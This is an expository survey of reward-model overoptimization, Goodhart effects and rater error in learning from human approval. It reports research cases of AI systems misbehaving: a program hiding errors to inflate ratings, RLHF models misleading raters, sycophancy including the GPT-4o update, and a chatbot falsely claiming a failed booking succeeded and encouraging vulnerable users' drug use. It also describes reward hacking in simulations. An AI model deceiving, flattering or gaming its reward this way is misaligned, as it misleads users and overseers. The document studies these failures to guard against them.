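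The best results came from keeping the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from its original state each time. A policy that continued from the previous round's endpoint couldn't recover from its early mistakes. The fresh labels reduced m − a, the reward model's error. They couldn't have revealed any judgement error, because the gold model was the standard of success.

Each round also optimizes before asking raters for their judgments. That is acceptable when raters only read the responses, but it would be dangerous when tuning a stimulator.

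### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers rarely have a limit d that holds at every option. They usually know a model's average error on ratings that they held back from training. On a dial with 21 settings, an average error of 0.1 points could mean no error at 20 settings and an error of 2.1 points at the other. If the model overestimates that setting, an optimizer is likely to choose it because of the error.

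The same problem arises with learned simulators. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) points out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. The paper converts average error into a worst-case bound by multiplying it by a coverage constant κ, the largest ratio of how often any policy of interest can visit a situation to how often that situation appears in the training data.

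In the dial example, the ratings are spread evenly over 21 settings and the optimizer may choose any one of them, so κ is 21, which gives the 2.1 points above. If all the ratings came from settings 0 to 5 but the optimizer could choose settings up to 10, κ would be infinite, and the average error would put no limit on the error at the chosen setting.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) work this out for language models in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. Training usually penalizes moving away from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. In theory, training with this penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(β × score) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where β is the optimization pressure.

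Suppose 99% of responses are good, with a true reward of 0, and 1% are bad, with a true reward of −1. The judge (an automated scorer) gives the good ones 0 and the bad ones +1. Its average error is 0.02, and a check of a few dozen typical responses would probably find nothing wrong. But with β = 5, training multiplies the odds of a bad response by 148, so bad responses make up 60% of the output. With β = 10, they make up 99.6%.

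Their theorem limits the regret of training on a corrected judge r when the true reward is h:

regret ≤ (β/2) · coverage factor · variance of (h − r)

The variance is over the responses that experts labelled. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between a response's probability under a trained model and its probability in that labelled sample, taken over the models trained on r, on h and on every mixture of the two. In the example with β = 5, if the labelled responses come from the starting model and the correction misses the error, the variance is 0.04 and the coverage factor is 60, so the bound is about 5.9. The actual regret, including the KL penalty, is about 1.0. (A constant error has no variance, so here too it does no harm to regret.)

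*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, regret must depend on both coverage and average squared reward error. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) shows that if the pool of examples misses a feature that the optimal policy uses, no choice of which examples to label can make up for that gap.

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose having experts label different responses. For each response, they define an "envelope", the highest probability that a model trained on any plausible reward could give it, and they choose responses for labelling in proportion to that probability. In practice, they sample from a model trained on the flawed judge and give more weight to responses that model rarely produces.

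The test used trivia questions where the user first states a wrong answer. The model could give either the correct answer or the user's, and it initially chose the user's 3.1% of the time. Training it on a judge that rewards agreement raised this rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary responses left the rate above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to correct answers. With 256 labels on envelope samples, the rate fell to 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer at least once took about 450 envelope samples, compared with more than 14,000 ordinary ones.

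A second test used notes summarizing doctor–patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. When its instructions were corrected using eight ordinary notes, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. With eight envelope notes, the share fell to 1.0%. Another language model stood in for the physicians, so this test doesn't show how well real experts' labels would work.

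The method needs a limit on how far the true reward can be from the judge's, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can usually verify one. It also depends on label collection being harmless. An expert can read a false answer or an invented blood pressure without hurting anyone. With the stimulator, the equivalent of labeling an envelope sample is testing a setting that the model rates highly but that the patient may find agonizing.

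Dann and colleagues encounter the same conflict with a different approach. They prove that the gap between a simulator and reality is at most a constant times the return of a policy trained to seek out the simulator's errors. Data from such a policy improve the simulator where accuracy matters most, and in their experiments cut prediction error there by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. But to collect these data, the policy has to act in the real environment, in the places where the simulator is most wrong.

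### Repairing a reward with new preferences

Sometimes a designer has a reward function that is mostly right and wants to fix the rest. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, write the true reward as the designer's proxy plus an unknown correction g, and learn g from preferences. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), repeats four steps:

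1. Train a policy on the proxy plus the current correction.
2. Run that policy and a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask people which of two runs they prefer, one from each policy.
4. Refit the correction to all the preferences so far.

A preference usually has more than one possible explanation. In one simulation, the proxy rewards average speed on a motorway, and self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramp so that nobody can merge. If the proxy gives blocking 10 points and ordinary driving 6, but people prefer ordinary driving, the correction could raise the 6 or lower the 10. PBRR's training loss penalizes corrections to the preferred run, so it mostly lowers the 10. It also penalizes corrections to pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly. Both penalties fade over the rounds, in case the proxy has other kinds of errors.

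The regret bound covers a version with extra exploration. This version keeps track of every policy that could still be optimal and finds the pair whose comparison would be most informative. It uses the current policy and the reference policy only if that pair is within a factor C₁ of the most informative one. If the true return is linear in d known features and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, cumulative regret grows like

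C₁ d √T

apart from logarithmic factors and constants for the size of the features and weights. Average regret therefore goes to zero. But an earlier method that learns the reward from scratch has the same bound up to constants, so the theorem doesn't show that starting from a proxy saves any preferences.

That evidence has to come from the experiments, which used a simpler version that always compares the current policy with the reference policy. The regret bound doesn't cover this version, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for it. Once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that preferences are noiseless and reflect how far each run falls short of optimal behaviour, and that every pair of runs is compared.

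The four simulated tasks were motorway traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. Each had a proxy known to be flawed. The insulin proxy, for instance, prioritized keeping treatment costs low, and the policy trained on it did so at the expense of the patient's health. After two rounds of repair, PBRR outperformed every rival method on three tasks and tied with the best on traffic. By the end it matched or beat all of them on all four tasks, and it always outperformed the reference policy. These results are averages over three runs per task.

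The simulator generated preferences from the true reward using the Bradley–Terry formula, so the judgement error was zero. With human raters, PBRR would repair the proxy towards approval. The transfer result would then add at most 2e per run to its regret, where e is now the limit on the judgement error over a whole run.

When the researchers trained policies on the repaired rewards for longer than PBRR had, performance held up or improved in the traffic and lockdown tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task. PBRR also finds a proxy's flaws by running the policy that exploits them, so the first comparisons in the insulin task came from a policy that was harming a simulated patient.

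## What if people approve of the wrong things?

The safety margin in the previous section needs a number, e, that limits how far approval can be from true value. Whether anyone can supply it depends on why people misjudge an option. A rater who is equally lenient about everything adds a fixed offset, which a single audit could measure. The common causes of judgement error are rarely that simple:

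| Cause | How the error behaves | Assumption of safe optimization that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Raters see only part of the outcome | Fixed for each option, but very different between options | The measured quantity is the one that has to stay above the threshold |
| Raters prefer agreement or confidence to accuracy | Fixed for each option, but the average grows as optimization favours overrated options | An error limit estimated at the start still holds for the options chosen later |
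| Raters judge before harm appears | Fixed for each option, or growing with use if the harm accumulates | An option's value doesn't depend on earlier trials |
| Raters' standards change | A moving target | The function stays the same during the search |

### Raters who see part of the outcome

A person who sees only some of an option's effects has to guess the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses a program that installs software while a human reads its log. The program can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean that the program skipped the installation or that it failed and hid the error.

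Suppose skipping is worth 0 to the user, a visible failure is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user only finds out later. If the rater thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure, they rate the log −0.6. A hidden failure therefore gets a better rating than a visible one, even though it is worse for the user. The judgement error for the hidden failure is 5.4 points.

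Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite problem is overjustification, where a program gives up real value to avoid being underrated, like a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done. Lang and colleagues proved a result for cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If a top-rated policy isn't truly the best, and a truly best policy isn't top-rated, then the top-rated policy must show at least one of these two faults relative to the truly best one.

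Correcting for the rater's beliefs can fail even if the designer knows those beliefs exactly. Suppose two successful installations, one with error messages switched on and one with them suppressed, produce identical logs, and the rater considers them equally likely. The first is worth 6 and the second 4. The rater's answers depend only on the average, 5, so they would be the same if the first were worth 0 and the second 10. A program that inferred those values instead would suppress error messages whenever it could.

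In general, let G list the true values of all possible courses of events, and let each row of the matrix B hold the rater's beliefs after one observation. The rater's choices depend on B·G, so even unlimited comparisons can't distinguish G from

G + G′ + c, where B·G′ = 0

Here c is a constant, and G′ can be any such list that some reward function could produce. In the example, G′ is (−6, +6), because half of −6 plus half of 6 is zero. Lang and colleagues call the set of possible G′ the ambiguity. Modelling the rater's beliefs works when the ambiguity contains only zero. In four small tests with simulated raters, ordinary training never found the best action, while training that allowed for the rater's beliefs found it three times. The researchers think one of those three successes was luck.

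Information from outside the ratings can still put a limit on the error. If the rater considers only outcomes that fit the evidence, approval and true value both lie between the values of the worst and best of those outcomes, so the error is at most the difference between those two values. For the stimulator, this limit is useful if a clinician can argue that whatever the patient fails to notice makes the outcome at most one point worse, but not if the unnoticed effects could include nerve damage.

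### A disputed experiment on misled raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes raters worse at judging its output. People had three minutes to check a model's answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a program. The researchers compared their verdicts with reliable labels, from readers without a time limit for the story answers and from a full set of software tests for the programs.

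People approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. People accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. With a reward model based on general preferences, they accepted 70.2% of wrong answers about stories, up from 46.7%.

In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined that paper's code. They found that the reward model never received the story, and that the model in training received such a short piece of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. Training could therefore reward answers for being persuasive but hardly for being correct. With the full story, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of falling slightly.

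The original paper's first author replied that human judges in an earlier study hadn't read the full story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other aids. Their study didn't repeat the human part of the experiment, retest the story-specific reward model or retrain the programming model, though it found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. The original figures are therefore weak evidence about how often well-run training misleads people, but better evidence of what happens when the reward comes from a judge who can't check the facts.

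### Raters who prefer agreement

People can have all the relevant facts and still prefer the worse answer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 804 people read descriptions of personal conflicts in which human readers had judged one party to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being that party and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the human readers. They rated the replies that took their side about 0.6 points higher in quality on a 7-point scale.

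If the sycophantic replies were really no better than the others, the judgement errors for the two kinds differ by at least 0.6, so e is at least 0.3. An experiment like this can show that a margin is too small, but a guarantee needs an upper limit on e.

The problem extends beyond replies written for experiments. The version of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

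*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how optimization turns a mild preference for agreement into a large effect. It uses the same idealized model of training as Dandapanthula and colleagues, with optimization pressure β. Agreement with false beliefs becomes more common if responses that agree with them have a higher average exp(β × reward) than responses that correct them. When β is small, comparing average rewards is enough.

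Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time. Correcting the user is truly worth 1 and agreeing is worth 0, but raters value corrections at 1 and agreement at 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would choose the agreeing answer in only 62% of comparisons.

| Optimization pressure β | Agrees with the false belief | Average approval | Average true value | Average judgement error |
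|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 29% | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 75% | 1.38 | 0.25 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 97% | 1.49 | 0.03 | 1.46 |

The raters' opinions are the same in every row. The error on an agreeing answer is always 1.5 points, so a limit on the error of any single response would still hold. But an average error measured on the starting model would be too low for the later rows, and by the last row the true average is almost five times as large.

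Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. They took factual questions to which the user had added a wrong answer or a challenge. For each one, they generated and scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had the higher average score and decreased on the others.

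Confident or evasive language can also win approval. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, the training also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

The mistaken approval may come from only a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about habits such as drug use. Some simulated users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the habit, and the text about them contained hints that they were gullible or dependent.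 Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

### Ratings that come too early

Some ratings honestly and accurately reflect how people feel at the time. In another of Williams and colleagues' simulations, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had worked. They would have rated it very differently after arriving at the airport and finding they had no ticket.

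*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested training on immediate reactions with real users of Meta's chatbot. Users give a heart to about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving it a small weight in one version and a larger weight in another. They compared each version with a baseline on at least a million prompts. With the small weight, hearts increased by 9.7% and helpfulness scores fell by 4%, while with the larger weight, hearts increased by 28% and helpfulness scores fell by 16%.

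People often leave a heart when a conversation ends well, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the larger weight used the word in 2.8% of its messages, compared with 0.72% for the baseline, and sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to users who were still writing.

The reward model predicted approval well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. But this only confirms that the model matched approval, and it couldn't show that a heart on a farewell is a poor reason to end a conversation.

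If each option causes its own fixed amount of delayed harm, follow-up data can in principle be used to set a safety margin for it. Harm that accumulates is harder for safe optimization to handle. A stimulator setting might be harmless for a day and damaging after a month, so its value depends on the history of trials, which SafeOpt's function f(x) does not include.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

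On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how fresh the model's data was. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

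The usual checks before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy itself. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive signals and launched the update.

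The trial measured thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. These are mostly forms of approval, like the signal the update added to training, so a larger trial would have measured the same preference more precisely.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it was validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions, which raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

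### Standards that change during the search

An option can also change the person who judges it. In a second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Afterwards, those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, than those who talked to the other version. Nobody could check each conflict independently, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the extra confidence was unjustified. But it does show that a single conversation can shift the standard by which someone would judge the next piece of advice.

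Longer exposure may have similar effects. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites Glickman and Sharot (2025), who found that repeated interaction with AI can alter people's perceptual, emotional and social judgements and amplify their biases.

SafeOpt can't account for changes in comfort over time, because its bounds never loosen. Suppose a patient's condition changes so that comfort at any setting can fall by up to 0.05 points per trial. After 40 trials, a lower bound of 6 guarantees only 4, but SafeOpt would still use 6. One could subtract 0.05 from the bound for each trial since the rating, but the device would then have to keep retesting its safe settings.

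That correction doesn't help if the patient becomes more lenient while their condition stays the same. New ratings are then less accurate than old ones, and an initial judgement error of 0.5 could grow to 2.5 over the same 40 trials. Asking the patient to rate a familiar setting again would show that something had changed, but not whether it was the patient's condition or their standards.

### Audits by experts

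Each proposed remedy uses evidence from outside the ordinary ratings. In an audit, experts with more time and information re-examine a sample of what people approved. Wen and colleagues did this kind of audit when they compared people's ratings with reliable labels, and they measured how often people accept something that is wrong.

An audit estimates an average or a rate for the current system. If experts check 300 random outputs and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful outputs could still be about 1%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them. In the example with β, an audit of the starting model would have measured only that model's average error, 0.3, so the experts would have to repeat the audit as optimization continued.

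Audits can be more precise when they target a known cause of error. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a test in which the model is asked each question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong answer suggested by the user. Questions the model gets wrong both times cancel out, so the difference in error rates is the effect of the user's belief. This measures how readily a model gives in, but not how much raters reward it for doing so.

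Experts can also notice a problem they can't measure. OpenAI's testers had no figure to compare with the positive trial results. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over concerns about behaviour even when trial results look good, so a concern like the testers' would no longer have to outweigh users' approval.

### Outcomes measured later

A delayed measure can estimate judgement error directly if it uses the same scale as true value. Suppose 25 patients use setting 3 for six months, and a clinical score is then 0.5 points below their first-day ratings on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points in the differences. The standard error is 0.4, so a cautious estimate of the average error is about 1.2 points. If the differences are normally distributed, about one patient in six has an error above 2.5 points. Hard safety for one patient would need a margin that covers that patient's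 error. These estimates cover only settings that people have used for six months.

Technology companies more often measure whether users come back. Han and colleagues found that people had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week if their share of messages with a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher. This is a correlation, and the odds of returning can't be converted into a limit on e. Return rates may also contain the error they are supposed to reveal, because Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to use the sycophantic AI again. Long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to weigh more heavily, could have the same flaw if it is measured by what users say or by how often they return.

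### Signals that approval can't override

With an independent safety constraint, we don't need to know e for the harm the constraint measures. In the GPT-4o update, by contrast, the signal that had restrained sycophancy was one reward among several, so other rewards could outweigh it. Han and colleagues suggest a similar constraint, which is to pursue hearts only where helpfulness is already high instead of mixing the two scores. But their helpfulness score comes from annotators' preferences, so it is only partly independent of approval.

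Shapira and colleagues derive a constraint for sycophancy in particular. The trained model may agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. Among all policies that obey this rule, the one closest to the ordinary trained policy results from subtracting a penalty from the reward of every agreeing response:

λ = max{0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)}

where m₁ and m₀ are the starting model's averages of exp(β × reward) over agreeing and correcting responses. In the earlier example, λ is 0.5 at every β, and the rate of agreement stays at 20%. This prevents the error from growing, but it doesn't remove the error that was there at the start. The researchers proved the result without testing how well it works in training.

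To apply the penalty, a program has to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them. Agreement can be implicit, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Williams and colleagues saw a similar problem when they used language models to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The filters helped in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler forms of manipulation. An independent signal therefore needs its own audit, which should check a sample of the outputs that passed.

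## How does this compare with reward-model overoptimization?

Reward-model overoptimization occurs when outputs score higher on the learned approval model but have lower true value. Measuring it requires scoring thousands of outputs for true value, and expert audits are too slow and expensive for that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of people. Wolf and colleagues used the same design to simulate repeated training rounds.

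### A gold model in place of people

The large "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues had a language model write pairs of responses to the same prompts, and they marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. In the main experiments, they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's responses for a proxy's score and recorded how the gold score changed.

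The gold score serves as both approval and true value, so anything that goes wrong is due to the proxy's own error.

They compared two optimizers. Best-of-n sampling has the language model write n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself so that its responses score higher. In both cases, the KL divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀:

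KL = average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)), over responses y drawn from π

The unit is the nat. A policy that drops half of its original responses (by probability) and doubles the probability of the rest has moved ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues used the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula gives an upper limit. For n = 8,192, the formula gives 9.01 − 1.00, or about 8.0 nats.

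Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The starting policy scores 0, and α and β are constants fitted to each set of results. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. According to the formulas, the gain falls back to zero when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. If both peaks came at 6 nats, the gains would reach zero at 24 and 44 nats. Reaching 24 nats with best-of-n is impractical because it would take about 70 billion responses per prompt. But the best-of-n formula, which was chosen using results for up to 1,000 responses, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, which was the limit of the tests.

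Larger proxies and more data led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to improve the gold score, and also to damage it. A budget of 8 nats that is safe for reinforcement learning can therefore be too large for best-of-n, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods.

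Noise in the proxy can't explain the falling part of the curves. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting responses with high proxy scores then raises the gold score by a fixed fraction of the rise in the proxy score:

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the gold scores and the proxy's errors have equal variance, half the apparent improvement is real, so the gold score rises less than the proxy score but never falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it did fall, so the errors must have been of another kind. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

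### How much can a set of comparisons buy?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain in gold score grows roughly like

√(min{ln M, K})

Whichever is smaller, the budget or the logarithm of the amount of data, limits the gain.

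In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold score with standard deviation σ, and only a fraction p of responses are relevant to a given prompt. The starting policy chooses without information about the scores. The proof gives two upper bounds, one from the budget and one from the data.

For the budget, a standard inequality limits how much a policy can raise an average by moving K nats. For any positive number t,

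gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The best choice of t gives an upper bound of σ√(2K). A budget of 8 nats can therefore raise the gold score by at most 4 standard deviations, however good the proxy is.

For the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Even a policy that knew the exact gold scores of all the compared responses could do no better than pick the best relevant one. The expected gain from doing so is at most

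σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, this is about 4.2 standard deviations, and moving more than 8.7 nats can't raise the ceiling further.

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get close to these ceilings. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a ranking. The policy then draws a random group of about e^K relevant responses and picks the highest-ranked one. Ranking √(2M) responses instead of 2M halves the logarithm, so for large budgets and data sets the gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. When answers are noisy, they use the share of comparisons a response wins instead of its exact rank, and the result has the same form.

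The theorem limits the gain in gold score but doesn't predict a decline. In this construction, the proxy gives each response its expected gold score given the data, so the proxy and gold scores agree on average for every policy. An excessive budget is therefore wasteful but harmless. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured requires a proxy that overrates responses on which there is little data.

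The test was a larger version of the original experiment. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold model with 70 billion parameters judged them in pairs. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any N. They then fitted four kinds of growth to these peaks. For the smallest proxy, the fits (R², where 1 is perfect) were:

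| Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |

With exact labels, the predicted form fits better than plain log M by 0.002, which is not a significant difference. With noisy labels, log M fits slightly better. The evidence for the square root comes from the two larger proxies, where it fits significantly better with exact labels.

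The range of M makes it hard to tell whether the growth follows √(ln M) or ln M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6 and its square root from 2.53 to 3.55. Plotted against ln M over this range, the square-root curve is almost straight, differing from a line joining its ends by at most about 4% of the total rise. The experiment does clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M.

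In either case, improvement takes a lot more data. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons raises the root-log term by only about 40%. The theory also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but Aouad and colleagues found that real ones aren't. They haven't yet tested the law with human preferences or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### When errors have heavy tails

The budget ceiling of σ√(2K) depends on extreme scores being very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed distributions, where extreme scores are less rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

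Suppose the proxy's error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x above 1. One response in a million then has an error above 1,000, and the average error among those is 2,000. A policy that gives such responses 0.5% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average proxy score by about 10 points with a KL divergence of only 0.04 nats from the original policy. If instead five in a million of its responses have errors above a million, the gain is again about 10 points, but the divergence is less than 0.0001 nats. If the proxy score were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would take at least 50 nats.

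Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed, then for any KL budget, however small, some policy within it has an arbitrarily high average proxy score. If true value is light-tailed and the budget is tiny, such a policy is hardly any better than the starting policy, because it behaves almost identically. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although in their theorems true value fails to improve rather than collapsing.

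If the error has light tails and is independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises true value without limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate it.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of ordinary text were roughly normal, while one of the tests on random text was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text with an extremely high score. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points, so this text didn't offer a way to get a high average score with little divergence. These tests measured the whole score, because measuring the error requires knowing the true value. But if the score is light-tailed, the error usually is too, because a heavy tail in the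 error would have to be cancelled out by one in the true value.

A bounded score removes the problem. A patient's comfort rating can't exceed 10, so no setting on the stimulator can have an error of 1,000. Another remedy replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. One version is the logarithm of the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's responses. Both policies in the example have a Rényi divergence of about 3.3 nats, however extreme their rare responses are. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a Rényi limit prevents unlimited growth in the proxy score for a class of heavy tails thinner than those in the example. Even with this limit, the score can still be inaccurate.

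### Benign, weak and strong Goodhart effects

These results are attempts to make Goodhart's law precise. The law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes as selection for a high proxy score gets stricter:

| Outcome | What happens to true value |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | It approaches its maximum, and the proxy remains correlated with it |
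| Benign | It approaches its maximum, although the correlation disappears |
| Weak | It stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum |

Earlier classifications assumed that the error was independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption in two cases. If the true value and the error are both normally distributed and the true value varies more, the outcome is benign, whatever the correlation between them. For example, if the true value has variance 4 and the error has variance 1, the true value rises by 0.8 points for every point of proxy score when the true value and the error are independent, and by 0.71 points when their covariance is 1.

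Their other case is a strong Goodhart effect. True value has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where true value is lowest. Selecting strictly for a high proxy score then mostly finds worthless options with huge errors. Surprisingly, a thinner tail makes this worse, because a given large error is then a stronger sign that true value is low. At a proxy score of 10, the average true value is roughly 0.01 when the probability of a large error x shrinks like 1/x², but only about 0.0001 when it shrinks like 1/x⁴.

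So it matters where large errors occur, as well as how common they are. In the medical-notes experiment, the judge made its errors on the worst notes, overrating those with invented vital signs.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply this classification to general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can write down such a system's true goal, so nobody can know the tails of the error distribution or find the breaking point in advance. They consider the strong outcome a plausible default and call for a principled limit on optimization.

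The argument about unknown tails is convincing, because ordinary outputs can't reveal errors that appear only in extraordinary ones. The RKHS norm has a similar problem. It is less clear that the strong outcome is the default, which Maier and colleagues infer from results for particular families of distributions and from the many ways a proxy can be wrong. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails, which suggests otherwise, but they tested only two fairly small reward models and didn't show where the errors occur.

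### Fixed objectives and catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information an objective must contain before a very capable optimizer can safely pursue it. In their model, an agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy depends only on outcomes and is fixed before the agent learns about the environment.

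They define a result as catastrophic if its true value falls below a safety threshold V, set somewhere between two baselines. The first is an agent that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. It is useless but mostly harmless, such as an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The second is an agent that expertly pursues an unrelated goal, which is much worse because it may rearrange the world to suit that goal.

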